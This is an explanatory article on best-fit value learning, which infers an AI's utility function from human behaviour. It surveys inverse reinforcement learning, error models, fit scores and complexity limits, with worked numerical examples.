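# Best-fit value learning: fitting a utility function of limited complexity to human behaviour

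## What does it mean to fit a utility function to human behaviour?

Best-fit value learning is a proposal for giving an artificial intelligence (AI) its goals. A program studies what people do and searches for the utility function that best accounts for it. A utility function is a rule that assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that a person prefers. The AI then acts to bring about outcomes with high numbers. Nobody needs to know the function beforehand or be able to state it. The program considers only functions up to a certain complexity, and the proposal sets this limit near the complexity of human values.

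The proposal belongs to AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people want. Its core method comes from econometrics and machine learning, where researchers have fitted preferences to choices for decades. Alignment researchers asked whether the same method could recover everything a person cares about, well enough for a machine far more capable than that person to act on the result.

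### One commuter, two roads

Suppose a woman drives to work each morning either by motorway or by a road along a lake, which takes four minutes longer. Over a hundred mornings she takes the lake road eighty times, and a program has to work out from this record what she wants from a commute.

The program first assumes a form for her utility function, say minus one point for each minute of driving plus *w* points for the lake. If *w* is more than 4, the lake road scores higher. If she always chose the higher-scoring road, she would then take the lake road every time, but on twenty mornings she didn't. So the program also assumes an error model, which describes how her choices depart from the best choices by her own utility function. In a common error model, she usually picks the better road, but picks the worse one more often when their scores are close. Under that model, a *w* somewhat above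 4 reproduces the eighty-to-twenty split.

The program then chooses the function that best fits the record from those within the complexity limit, which caps the length of a function's description. The limit excludes, for example, a function with a special bonus for the motorway on exactly those twenty dates, which would match the record perfectly but be useless on the hundred-and-first morning. An AI uses the chosen function to plan trips. If the city opens a bridge next year, the AI can score the bridge route by its travel time and view, even though the woman has never driven it.

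Perhaps, instead, she cares only about travel time, wrongly believes that the lake road is quicker, and sometimes makes a mistake. This explanation fits the same hundred mornings as the first, but an AI would send her past the lake if it acted on the first and onto the motorway if it acted on this one. The program always fits a utility function together with an error model, and only the utility function then guides the AI.

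For decisions that follow one another in time, researchers usually work with a reward function, which does the same job step by step: *r*(*s*, *a*) is the payoff for taking action *a* in state *s*. A policy is a full description of what an agent would do after any sequence of observations. In simpler models, where the present state holds everything that matters, a policy reduces to a probability for each action in each state. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the value of following a policy π from a starting state *s* as

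V_π(s) = E_π [ r(s₀, a₀) + β r(s₁, a₁) + β² r(s₂, a₂) + … ], with s₀ = s.

E_π is the average over the outcomes that chance and the policy could produce, and the discount factor β, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A perfectly rational agent follows the policy that maximises this value. A planner is any map from a reward function to a policy. Perfect maximisation is one planner, and an error model specifies a less perfect one. Reinforcement learning, the standard method of training agents by trial and error, starts from a reward function and looks for a good policy. Inverse reinforcement learning does the reverse, and Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour.

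Barnes and colleagues (2023) applied the idea in the commuter example to real travellers. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, they learned route preferences from people's trips and reported a 16 to 24 per cent improvement in route quality at a global scale. Rawat and Rust report that the model had 360 million parameters and used 110 million trips, and as of August 2026 they knew of no larger published application. So the method works at scale for one narrow purpose, in a domain where most people know roughly what they are doing.

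### Two assumptions that the approach gives up

People may not be able to state their values precisely. The commuter could tell an interviewer that she likes the lake, but she would struggle to say how many minutes it is worth to her, or how that number changes with rain or a late start. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) gave driving as a task where it may be hard to write down exactly how a driver trades off the different things they care about, and proposed learning from an expert's demonstration instead.

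The other assumption is that people act on their values perfectly. Early work on inverse reinforcement learning kept this assumption. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, recalled on the podcast AXRP in December 2020 that the existing techniques had all assumed humans were optimal. He called this clearly false because people are systematically biased.

The assumptions come apart in both directions. A smoker may say precisely what she wants and fail to act on it, while a good driver may act on his preferences almost without fault and have no words for them. They also differ in what it costs to drop them. Doing without statements costs data, and behaviour is plentiful. Doing without perfection is harder, because the program then needs an error model, and the error model competes with the utility function to explain the same choices. As *Training human models is an unsolved problem* puts the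 trade, each allowance for laziness or bias adds a degree of freedom and leaves the modelled values less determined. (Taken to its limit, this becomes an impossibility result: *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* reports that behaviour reveals preferences only to someone who already assumes something about the agent's rationality.)

### Writing values down, asking for them, copying people

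Human values are hard to write down by hand because there is so much to specify. Yudkowsky's *Complexity of value* describes the idea that a utility function would have to contain a large amount of data to serve people well without further observation of them, and that an AI with simple preferences would not act acceptably. Fitting a utility function to human behaviour gets that data from the behaviour. If human values are that complex, the limit on the function's complexity can't be low.

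A commenter under Shah's *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018) argued that fitting a utility function to behaviour only moves the difficulty of specifying a goal by hand, because someone still has to specify what in the world counts as the human, how to interpret a person who contradicts herself, and which rule turns actions into goals. Those specifications can go wrong just as a handwritten goal can. Shah conceded most of this. The best argument for fitting here is that a rule for interpreting behaviour may be much shorter than the values it recovers, and so easier to get right.

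Shah counts both speech and deeds as behaviour, so asking people what they want is not a separate method. Asking people how they want their lives to go, and believing their answers, assumes a particular error model in which anything a person does may be a mistake except what she says on that subject. A reply in the comment thread under *What is ambitious value learning?* makes this point and adds that the model could be wrong. For example, people say they want freedom from manipulation, but some of them might have been better off letting the AI argue with them about what they care about.

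The method most similar to fitting a utility function is imitation learning, or behavioural cloning, which trains a system on pairs of situations and actions until it does what the person would have done. It fits only a policy, and it doesn't need to assume that the actions were good. A perfect imitator of the commuter takes the lake road on 80 mornings in 100. If she goes that way because she misjudges the distance, the imitator reproduces her mistake, and more accurate training only makes it match her more closely. Because the imitator makes only the choices she would have made, imitation can't exceed human performance, although a copy may have the useful advantages of running faster than the original and never tiring.

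A known reward function doesn't limit a system to human performance. In chess the reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and programs trained by self-play on that reward alone now play better than any human. A fitted reward function could in principle let systems exceed human performance on tasks where nobody can write the reward down, provided the error model correctly identifies which parts of the human policy to discard. Otherwise, inverse reinforcement learning is an indirect form of imitation. Abbeel and Ng showed that their algorithm produces a policy that performs close to the expert's, as measured by the expert's unknown reward function, even though the algorithm may never recover that function.

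Fitted preferences can also predict behaviour in situations where there is no behaviour to imitate. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark by Gillingham and colleagues. Denmark has long taxed new cars so heavily, and changed the rate so little, that a model trained to imitate past purchases would have little evidence of what Danes would do under a lower tax. Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the existing tax, then computed how they would behave under other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

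In *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, Shah gives an economic argument against settling for human-level performance. If safe techniques can't exceed that level, people will probably use unsafe techniques that do.

### The easy goal inference problem

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano isolates the hard part of fitting a utility function to human behaviour. He assumes that the AI has unlimited computing power and the complete human policy, a lookup table of what the person would do after making any sequence of observations. The task is then to "find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants".

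These enormous concessions remove the difficulty of search and the shortage of data, since the table covers situations that the person will never meet. They also remove the need for a utility function, because any reasonable representation will do. Christiano still thought the general problem was wide open, and he expected it to stay very hard even when the human lives in a toy universe and makes relatively simple decisions.

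The table records every choice but doesn't show which ones were mistakes. Identifying mistakes requires an error model from outside the table, and the models in use were crude. They treated mistakes as noise in the observations, or as random choice with a lean towards better actions. Christiano argued that human decisions come from a mess of interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction, rather than from a rational agent with some noise added. The likeliest principled answer to what a brain optimises is therefore something like reproductive success, which nobody wants an AI to maximise on their behalf. The usual training methods can't find a better error model, because they reward accuracy, which is the wrong target here. He doubted that a full account of human imperfection would be any easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour. Progress in cognitive science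 might reveal what a brain optimises, but he thought it much more likely to show that the question had no definite meaning.

This argument is one researcher's judgement about difficulty, not a proof. He allowed an exception for narrow domains, where people behave roughly rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. His example of an easier task is driving from one place to another, which is the kind of task in the Google Maps result. His harder examples are designing a city, running a company and setting good policies. The argument is strong mainly because slow computers and too little observation don't explain the difficulty. If they were the only obstacles to value learning, the easy version of the problem would be easy.

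### From Ng and Russell to ambitious value learning

Economists were inferring preferences from choices well before computer scientists did; Rawat and Rust trace the economists' methods to work from 1973 and 1987. In machine learning, Stuart Russell raised the inverse problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998), and two years later he and Andrew Ng gave the first algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Ng and Russell wanted to model how humans and animals learn and to build agents that do well in a particular domain. They regarded the reward function as "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*).

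In their abstract, Ng and Russell define the problem as extracting a reward function from optimal behaviour, so they had no error model. Even for optimal behaviour, many reward functions make the same policy optimal (a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal), so they had to add a rule for choosing the one under which the observed policy stands out most from the alternatives. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir replaced the single answer with a probability distribution over reward functions, which combines prior knowledge with evidence from the expert's actions. Their model also let the expert sometimes choose worse actions, so it included a simple error model.

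Alignment researchers had a different purpose. As Shah described the reasoning on AXRP, a superintelligent system would look like an expected utility maximiser, so all that remained was to decide which utility function it maximised, and learning one from people was a natural way to do that. By 2020 he no longer agreed with the premise, but in 2018 he had examined the programme in a series of posts, under the name "ambitious value learning". *What is ambitious value learning?* defines the term as learning an explicit utility function from human behaviour for an AI to maximise. The function has to capture what humans care about well enough for the AI to make the world better for them than they could have made it themselves.

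Shah studied the idea under assumptions as generous as Christiano's, and treated the easy goal inference problem as the same problem. He assumed as much computing power and data as anyone could want, including records of how a person would act in any simulated environment, given false memories of how she got there. This let him set aside several practical failures, such as an AI that acts on the function before the learning has converged. He said at the outset that he would argue that ambitious value learning was difficult and probably the wrong thing to aim for.

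One dispute in the comments under that post is over whether people have a true utility function at all, since they contradict themselves. Shah replied that one could in theory rank all possible sequences of actions, take the best, and construct a utility function for which that sequence is optimal. A commenter answered that this argument depended entirely on the word "best", since nobody can say what standard would make the ranking free of mistakes. Shah agreed that he was using the word normatively. Best-fit value learning requires only the closest match that the complexity limit allows, not the true function. But "closest" also needs a standard, which anyone who builds a version of the proposal has to supply through three decisions.

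The builder must decide how to score fit. Suppose one model always predicts the lake road, while another gives it an eighty per cent chance each day and names it as the likelier choice. Both are right on eighty of the commuter's hundred mornings, so counting correct guesses gives them the same score. Scoring each model by the probability it assigns to the whole record would distinguish them.

The builder must also decide how complex the function can be. If the limit is too low, the function leaves out the lake and the program treats eighty mornings as errors, while a limit that is too high lets the function again include a bonus for twenty particular dates.

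The builder must also decide how the function should value situations that the observed behaviour doesn't cover. The hundred mornings include no flood and no ferry, and they give no evidence of whether the woman would give up her view to spare a village the traffic. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) calls this the value generalization problem, and proposes inferring some of a person's values from her other values as well as from what she does. An AI that maximises the function can't leave the matter open, because it will act on whatever number the function assigns to the flood, whether or not the record supports it.

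## How is the match between a utility function and behaviour scored?

A model's likelihood is the probability it assigns to the whole record of a person's behaviour. The model that always predicts the lake road has a likelihood of zero, because it assigns zero probability to what the commuter did on twenty of the mornings. Among models that treat all mornings alike, the one that gives the lake road an eighty per cent chance each day has the highest likelihood.

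Likelihood is the usual score in machine learning and in much of economics. Other economists count the corrections needed to make a person's choices consistent, and some alignment researchers measure how unlikely it is that chance would serve a given utility function as well as the person's behaviour does. These scores usually favour the same function when behaviour is consistent, but they can favour different ones when it isn't, because each defines a mistake differently.

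### Likelihood and the noisily rational model

Likelihood requires an error model that gives every possible choice a probability. The usual one, already assumed for the commuter, is the noisily rational model. Bergen, Evans and Tenenbaum, in *Learning Structured Preferences*, write the probability that a person with utility function *u* makes choice *c* as

P(c | u) ∝ exp(β · u(c)).

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing each option's exp(β · u) by the total over all the options gives probabilities that sum to 1. The number β measures how close the person is to perfect rationality. At β = 0 she picks at random, and when β is large she picks the best option almost every time. Between two options, the odds of *x* over *y* are exp(β · (u(x) − u(y))), so mistakes are common when the two utilities are close and become rarer as the gap grows.

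The value inferred for the lake depends on β. The commuter chose the lake road four times as often as the motorway, so β · (w − 4) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. The lake is then worth 6.8 minutes of driving to her if β = 0.5, 5.4 minutes if β = 1, and 4.1 minutes if β = 10. These pairs of β and w fit the hundred mornings equally well. Data from mornings with a different detour length would help determine both values. If roadworks stretched the detour to six minutes and she then split her trips evenly, only w = 6 and β = 0.69 would fit both sets of mornings, assuming she chooses as carefully during roadworks as before.

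The commuter's utility is measured in a fixed unit, minutes. Without such a unit, even varied data can't separate β from the size of the utilities, because doubling every utility and halving β leaves every probability unchanged. In that case, researchers fix β by convention.

To get from choices back to utilities, Bergen and colleagues apply Bayes' theorem:

P(u | C) ∝ P(C | u) · P(u).

*C* is the set of observed choices, P(C | u) is their likelihood under the utility function *u*, and the prior P(u) is the plausibility of *u* before any choices are observed. A prior can favour simple functions, which is one way to build in a complexity limit. The method predicts the next choice by averaging over all the candidate functions, each weighted by its probability given the evidence, rather than keeping only the best one.

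The researchers tested whether ordinary people infer each other's preferences in this way by giving 480 online participants short scenarios. In one, John had chosen a holiday with three beach days and four cruise days over one with four beach days and two cruise days, and participants said whether he should next take five of each or eight beach days and two cruise days. The model could assume that the goods were substitutes, where each extra unit adds the same amount; complements, which are useful only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels; or a third kind, where each extra unit of a good adds less than the last. Participants clearly treated complements differently from the other two, but showed no sign of distinguishing substitutes from the third kind. A crude rule of thumb, "take the bundle with most of the better good", also matched their answers closely in all the scenarios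 without complements. So a utility model can fit people's judgments well even when a process that never computes a utility fits them about as well. The researchers also set β at 15 because that value fitted the participants' answers. The study measured how people guess at preferences, so it can't show that the guesses were right.

### Counting corrections

Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, score fit without any β. Take a candidate ranking of the options and look at one choice. Count the options on the menu that the ranking places above the one the person took. A diner who takes the second-best of ten dishes needs one correction, or swap, and a diner who takes the worst needs nine. The swaps index is the average number of swaps under whichever ranking makes that average smallest:

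I(f) = min over rankings P of Σ f(M, a) · |{x in M : x P a}|.

Here f(*M*, *a*) is the share of recorded choices in which the person faced menu *M* and took *a*, and "*x* P *a*" means that the ranking places *x* above *a*. The ranking that achieves the minimum is the estimate of what the person wants. An index of zero means that a single ranking explains every choice. Apesteguia and Ballester advise more caution about the ranking as the index rises.

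Older indices measure inconsistency differently. Houtman and Maks proposed counting the observations an analyst would have to throw away to make the rest consistent, so the diner's worst choice and her second-best choice count as equally bad. Afriat's index measures how much of a shopper's budget the analyst would have to ignore to make her choices consistent, so it depends on prices, even though people don't always prefer the more expensive dish.

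Apesteguia and Ballester also prove that their method finds the true ranking when, for every pair of options, the person chooses the better one more often than the worse one across all the menus that contain both. Any wrong ranking has two neighbouring options in the wrong order. Exchanging them affects only the choices in which the person took one of the two while the other was available, and since she took the better one more often, the exchange lowers the total. Repeating this step leads to the true ranking. The condition holds for the noisily rational model, for a person whose hand sometimes slips, and for a person for whom controlling her choices takes effort. It can fail for someone who overlooks options, because she may rarely choose a good product that she rarely notices. Lu and Netzer extended the index to consumers who choose among infinitely many bundles of goods. Their version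 of the condition also holds for several models of imperfect choice and fails for others.

A ranking orders outcomes but doesn't show how much better one is than another, so an AI can't use it alone to decide whether to accept a small risk of the worst outcome for a good chance of the best. The index can, however, be restricted to preferences that settle such gambles. Finding the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise choices is also NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast in every case as the number of options grows.

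The swaps index and the noisily rational model can disagree about what a person likes most. Suppose a man picks tea over coffee 55 per cent of the time, tea over juice 55 per cent, and coffee over juice 95 per cent, with 100 comparisons for each pair. The ranking tea, coffee, juice needs 95 swaps, and moving coffee to the top raises this to 105, so the swaps index puts tea first. When every pair is compared equally often, the noisily rational model's best-fitting utilities rank options by how many times each was chosen. The man chose coffee 140 times and tea 110 times, so this model puts coffee first. We can't tell from the 300 choices whether he chooses more carelessly when tea is on offer. If he does, tea is the right answer, and the noisily rational model gets it wrong because it assumes the same β for every menu.

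### How well the behaviour serves the function

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who works on the mathematical theory of agents, proposed a different kind of score. Given a description of a person, she would choose the utility function that makes it most reasonable to call that person an intelligent agent. For example, a mother who seems hopeless at maximising money may seem very capable at maximising time with her children.

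Kosoy first worked out the case of a perfectly rational agent. Let *M* now be the set of all probability distributions over outcomes that the agent's available policies could produce, and let μ be the distribution that its actual policy produces. The utility functions compatible with the behaviour are

C(μ) = { u : E_μ[u] ≥ E_ν[u] for every ν in M }.

This set is a cone, meaning that adding two of its members, or multiplying one by a positive number, gives another member. If a woman can have any of three outcomes and takes A, the cone contains every function that puts A on top, whatever the order of B and C. Kosoy's rule would pick a function from the interior of the cone, perhaps near its centre. If the woman's policy also includes taking B for certain over a coin toss between A and C, then B must be worth at least the average of A and C, and the cone narrows. Kosoy argued that the cone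 generally keeps narrowing as the situation becomes more complex, so that for a complex enough life the centre lies close to the true function.

A critic asked what this would recover from a committee, where the right answer seems to be some bargain among the members. Kosoy answered that if the committee acts efficiently, so that no other policy would help one member without hurting another, the cone contains a weighted sum of the members' utility functions. The critic replied that almost no real committee has reached an efficient compromise, and that assuming one skips the hard part. The same reply applies to one imperfect person. By definition, if her policy is not the best one for her utility function, the cone leaves that function out. (Kosoy's answer relied on what a person would choose after longer deliberation.)

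Her later formula drops the assumption of perfect choice. It belongs to a proposal called PreDCA, in which an AI identifies its user and then acts on the user's utility function. The probability that the user has utility function *U* is

P(U) ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / Pr[ U(π) ≥ U(π*) ].

π* is the user's policy, π is a random policy, and K(U) is the Kolmogorov complexity of *U*, the number of bits in the shortest program that computes it. The denominator is the chance that a random policy does at least as well by *U* as the user does. A function scores well if it is short to describe and hard to serve by luck. Taking logarithms to base 2 gives a score in bits. For the commuter, a driver who tossed a fair coin every morning would take the lake road on at least 80 mornings out of 100 about once in 1.8 billion attempts. That earns "the more lake mornings, the better" about 31 bits, minus the bits it takes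 to write the function down.

The result depends on what "random" means. One reader of the proposal pointed out that if every sequence of actions is equally likely, an absurd function can win: it pays 1 for acting exactly as this particular brain would act, and 0 for anything else. Every further action makes a perfect match by luck less likely, so over a long life the function gains more bits than a complete description of the brain costs. Kosoy's later overview, *the learning theoretic agenda status 2023*, offers a version that avoids this. Here the difficulty of doing as well as the user is the length of the shortest program that manages it, and the score is

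g(π*) = max over U of [ min K(π) − K(U) ],

where the minimum runs over all policies π that do at least as well by *U* as π* does. The absurd function now gains nothing, since describing it takes about as many bits as describing the behaviour it rewards.

Discussion of the overview exposed two weaknesses. A program that searches through every possible plan can be very short yet extremely effective, so an excellent agent may get a low score. Kosoy agreed, and expects the measure to remain a toy until it also accounts for computing time. She had conjectured that a perfectly optimal policy would almost completely determine its utility function. A reader asked whether one could alter the function far from anything the policy does, such as by changing the value of a strange Go position that the player never allows. Kosoy conceded that the conjecture as stated was "obviously false". One can set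 the utility to zero after any action the agent never takes, and its policy remains optimal.

The overview itself raises a further difficulty for using value learning to help people. The inference is presumably exact only in the limit of perfect agents, and nobody can improve on what a perfect agent already does. An AI has room to help a less capable person, but errors in the inferred function may cancel the benefit of its greater skill. Kosoy proposes modelling the AI's advantage explicitly, for example as faster computing hardware applied to the same goals.

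Related scores measure whether a system pursues goals at all. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) compares two ways of drawing a policy. The first draws at random from all policies. The second draws a random reward function, then a near-optimal policy for it. A policy counts as more goal-directed the more likely the second method is to produce it, relative to the first. This is worth checking before fitting a utility function, because a best-fitting one exists even for things without goals, such as rocks.

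*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) links this family to likelihood. To cover agents of every level of competence, it considers the most random policies that reach each achievable level of expected utility. On this measure, a policy that minimises a utility function can be as goal-directed as one that maximises it. This makes sense for detecting goals, because reliable failure is also unlikely to happen by chance. A value learner needs an extra rule, because a utility function and its negative could otherwise get the same score.

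### Utilities in a world without labelled agents

All the scores so far require someone to identify the person, her options and her choices beforehand. Oesterheld (2018), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, tried to do without this step. He wanted a mathematical statement of preference utilitarianism, the view that one should satisfy the preferences of all beings as far as possible, for a world described only in physical terms. His model world is a cellular automaton, a collection of cells that each hold one of a few values and change together by a fixed rule. A "structure" is any pattern of values on a finite set of cells. Some structures might be animals, but most are debris, and the model has no labels to tell them apart.

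For a structure *str* that exists at time *i*, Oesterheld writes

P(u | str@i) = P(str@i | u) · P(u) / P(str@i).

The likelihood P(str@i | u) is the chance that an approximately rational being who wanted to maximise *u* would have put this structure there at that time. The being is imaginary, but it lets us replace the vague question "what is this thing's goal?" with a question about how data arise, which we can answer using Bayes' theorem. P(u) is again a prior that favours simple functions.

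This gives easily satisfied goals a low score without a special rule. Disorder increases around nearly every structure, yet hardly anyone would say that a stone wants disorder. In the formula, a designer who wanted disorder could have used almost any structure. The probabilities of these structures must sum to 1, so each has a tiny probability. Kosoy's denominator has the same effect, since random policies also serve such a goal well.

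Oesterheld then defines the welfare of a structure as the average of all possible utility functions, weighted by their probabilities and applied to the entire history of the world, rather than selecting the most probable function. An AI built on this average would give some weight to the second most likely account of the commuter, so it might avoid a plan that was slightly better on the most likely account but terrible on the other. Averaging requires a common scale, because *u* and 2*u* describe the same preferences but 2*u* counts twice as much in a sum. Oesterheld leaves that problem open. He also says that both the prior and the likelihood involve subjective choices, and that the structure has no true utility function for the inference to discover.

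### Three choices in a circle

Suppose a woman compares each pair of options 100 times. She picks A over B 80 per cent of the time, B over C 80 per cent and C over A 60 per cent, so her majority choices form a cycle. With β set to 1, the best-fitting utilities under the noisily rational model are about 0.27 for A, 0 for B and −0.27 for C.

| Choice | Observed | Predicted by the fit |
|---|---|---|
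| A over B | 80% | 57% |
| B over C | 80% | 57% |
| A over C | 40% | 63% |

The fit misses each pair by 23 percentage points. Each pair was again compared equally often, so the fitted utilities depend only on how many times she chose each option. She took A 120 times, B 100 times and C 80 times, and the fit reproduces those totals exactly. A second woman who chose in the proportions of the right-hand column would get the same utilities, although her choices contain no circle. Changing β doesn't improve the fit, because it only rescales the utilities. A table of the observed percentages predicts the first woman's choices better than coin tosses do, and the best utility function achieves only about 13 per cent of that improvement, measured by the logarithm of the likelihood.

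The swaps index gives the same order. The ranking A, B, C needs 100 swaps in the 300 choices, and the next-best rankings need 140. A score like Kosoy's also gives this order. If A is worth 1, B is worth 0 and C is worth −1, a person choosing by coin toss would do as well as this woman less than once in a thousand attempts. All three methods would lead an AI to give her A when the options are A and C, though she chooses C three times in five.

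One possible justification is that she has a single stable ranking and sometimes slips. If so, her choices between A and B and between B and C are also evidence about A and C, and strong indirect evidence can outweigh a weak direct majority. This is reasonable when data are scarce, because with five comparisons for each pair, a circle like this could be luck. With a hundred, the result for each pair lies nearly five standard deviations from the prediction, so slips of the assumed kind can't explain it. The utilities are still the best of their kind, because a best fit always exists, even if it is poor.

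A reason to distrust her comparisons of A with C in particular would also justify overruling her. For example, she might have made them late at night, or somebody might have misled her about A. The percentages don't include this information.

Her circular choices may also not be mistakes. A guest may take the large slice of cake over the medium one, except when the large slice is the last on the plate. If the description of an outcome includes the option she turned down, "C when the alternative was A" and "C when the alternative was B" are different outcomes, so her choices are no longer inconsistent. A function that rewards taking A over B, B over C and C over A matches 220 of her 300 choices and scores about 53 bits better than coin tossing, while the function that values A, B and C in that order scores about 11 bits better. If the function that includes the alternatives takes fewer than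 some 42 extra bits to write, it has the better overall score, and the AI would leave her choice of C over A alone. The definition of an outcome therefore partly determines which choices the AI will treat as mistakes.

Bernheim and Rangel, two economists, proposed a rule that overrules people's choices much less readily, placing *x* above *y* only if the person never takes *y* when *x* is available. The rule gives no ranking for this woman, because she sometimes takes each option over each of the others. Apesteguia and Ballester describe a record in which the rule and their own index contradict each other. The record has many choices of *x* over *y* and *y* over *z*, and a few in which *z* was available and the person did not take *x*. The index ranks *x* above *z* based on the indirect evidence, while the cautious rule ranks *z* above *x*. The cautious rule never contradicts a direct choice,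 but it gives an AI no guidance when people waver, which is when they might most want help.

The case for trusting the fit rests on the premise that approximate maximisation of preferences describes human behaviour well. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) rejects this premise, which it identifies as one of the theses behind a broad "preferentist" approach, and argues that alignment should stop treating preferences as basic. Kosoy defends the premise. She observes that people recognise much of their irrational behaviour as irrational and change it once they learn of it, which suggests that they have values that the behaviour failed to serve. She adds that asking whether an AI is good for someone presupposes that the person has more or less definite values. Her observation supports overruling only the choices that the woman herself would take back, which would not include C if she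 looked at the table and stood by all three of her majorities.

### An agent with three rankings

The answer in the A, B, C example can't be checked, because nobody knows what the woman really wants. *Value Learning for Irrational Toy Models* (orthonormal, 2017) describes an artificial agent whose inner workings are known. The agent has three separate rankings of outcomes. If an available action's outcome beats all the others on at least two of the rankings, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it chooses at random.

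Such an agent can easily have cyclic preferences. If its rankings, from best to worst, are A B C, B C A and C A B, it always chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, because two of the three rankings favour each choice. When offered all three outcomes together, it picks at random. A likelihood fit gives the outcomes equal utilities. Under the swaps index, three rankings tie for the best fit, and each contradicts a choice the agent always makes.

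Nobody can say which of A, B and C this agent "really" prefers, but orthonormal proposes a test that doesn't require an answer. If all three rankings place outcome *X* above outcome *Y*, a value learning method should never bring about *Y* when it could have brought about *X*. The test is deliberately weak. A human brain is far messier than three rankings and a vote, so there is little reason to trust a method with people if it fails on this simple agent.

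When the record compares every pair of outcomes equally often, likelihood and the swaps index both preserve a unanimous preference for X over Y. X beats Y and everything that Y beats, so it ranks higher on either score. With an incomplete record, both can fail. For example, an agent might have the rankings W X Y Z, X Y Z W and Z W X Y, which all place X above Y. If the record contains only three kinds of choice, the agent might always take Y over Z, Z over W and W over X, each favoured by two rankings to one. The only ranking that fits these choices is Y Z W X. It explains every observation, so the swaps index is zero and no measure of inconsistency reveals the problem. An AI that acted on this ranking would choose Y over X, against the agent's unanimous preference.

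## How complex should the fitted function be?

A builder has to measure how complex a function is and decide how much complexity a better fit can justify. These choices should rule out a function that rewards the motorway on twenty particular dates, but allow one that values the lake. The proposal sets the limit near the complexity of human values, which works only if someone can estimate that complexity.

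### Measuring complexity in bits

A function's description length is the number of bits needed to write it down in a fixed language. One bit records the answer to one yes-or-no question. A function can have many descriptions, and the length of the shortest is its Kolmogorov complexity, written K(U) in Kosoy's formulas. A string that repeats a two-digit pattern thirteen times has low complexity, because a small program can print it from the pattern and the number 13. A string of coin tosses usually has no description shorter than itself.

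Vereshchagin and Vitányi explain in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* that a short description of data often has two parts. For observations of the planets, the first part is the law of gravity and the second is the particular numbers needed to derive those observations from the law. In value learning, the first part is the utility function and the second records where the person's choices departed from it.

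A limit of a million bits is meaningful only once the builder specifies a language, because the length of a function's description depends on the language used. Any general-purpose programming language can imitate any other by using a translation program, so changing the language changes the complexity of every function by at most a constant, roughly the length of the translator. That constant matters little when the descriptions are very long, but it could matter a lot for a utility function. For example, a function that rewards friendship takes only a few bits to describe in a language with a word for friendship, while a language with words only for the positions of atoms would first need definitions of people and affection.

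The length also depends on what the AI already knows. The conditional complexity K(*x* | *y*) is the length of the shortest program that computes *x* when given *y*. An AI that has learned a detailed model of the world could describe friendship by pointing to a concept in that model, so K(values | model) may be far smaller than K(values), and the limit should cover only the extra bits. However, it is hard to separate the model from the values. According to *Ah Motiva 2* (2025), the mental elements that make up a value support one another. If a woman lost everything she knew about a friend, she might still feel warmth on seeing him, but the feeling could fade quickly with nothing to draw her back into their old ways of being together. Someone counting bits could assign her knowledge of the friend to either the world model or the utility function, and the choice would greatly change the length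 of the utility function.

### A fixed limit or a penalty

Under a fixed limit, the program considers every function *u* of at most *k* bits and keeps the one that fits best:

minimise L(D | u), subject to L(u) ≤ k.

L(*u*) is the length of the function. L(*D* | *u*) is the number of bits needed to write down the person's choices *D* for a reader who already has the function and its error model. An efficient code uses log₂(1/*p*) bits for a choice with probability *p* under the model, so minimising L(*D* | *u*) is the same as maximising the likelihood.

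Under a penalty there is no cap, and the program minimises a sum:

L(u) + L(D | u).

*A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* presents this sum as the crude, two-part version of a general method for choosing between models. An extra detail stays in the function only if it saves more bits in describing the choices than it costs to write. (The sum leaves out the length of the error model, and a rule that counted the two together could favour different functions.)

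Suppose a program has a record of 200 choices, each between two options. Without a model, encoding each choice takes one bit. A utility function that depends only on money takes 10 bits to describe and predicts 70 per cent of the choices. Given this function, each of the 140 correctly predicted choices takes log₂(1/0.7), or 0.51 bits, to encode, and each of the other 60 takes log₂(1/0.3), or 1.74 bits. The whole record therefore takes about 176 bits, in addition to the 10 for the function. A function that depends on money, friendship and rest takes 40 bits to describe and predicts 85 per cent of the choices. A lookup table takes 200 bits and predicts all of them.

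| Function | Bits for the function | Bits for the choices | Total | Best fit when the limit *k* is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (coin tossing) | 0 | 200 | 200 | below 10 |
| Money | 10 | 176 | 186 | 10 to 39 |
| Money, friendship and rest | 40 | 122 | 162 | 40 to 199 |
| Lookup table | 200 | 0 | 200 | 200 or more |

The function with three values has the lowest total, so it wins under the penalty. Under a fixed limit on complexity, any of the four can win, depending on the limit. If the limit is 200 bits or more, the program picks the lookup table, which gives no prediction for the 201st choice. The table has the same total as coin tossing because it only moves the record of choices from the error term to the complexity term.

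A builder can also multiply the function's length by a weight γ, so that each of its bits counts for more or less than a bit of unexplained choice. In the example, the three-value function is selected for any γ between about 0.76 and 1.81, so the result doesn't depend on the exact weight. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues expressed their goal of compressing a neural network as a weighted sum of this kind. In practice they used a fixed limit, setting the size of the description and minimising the error for that size.

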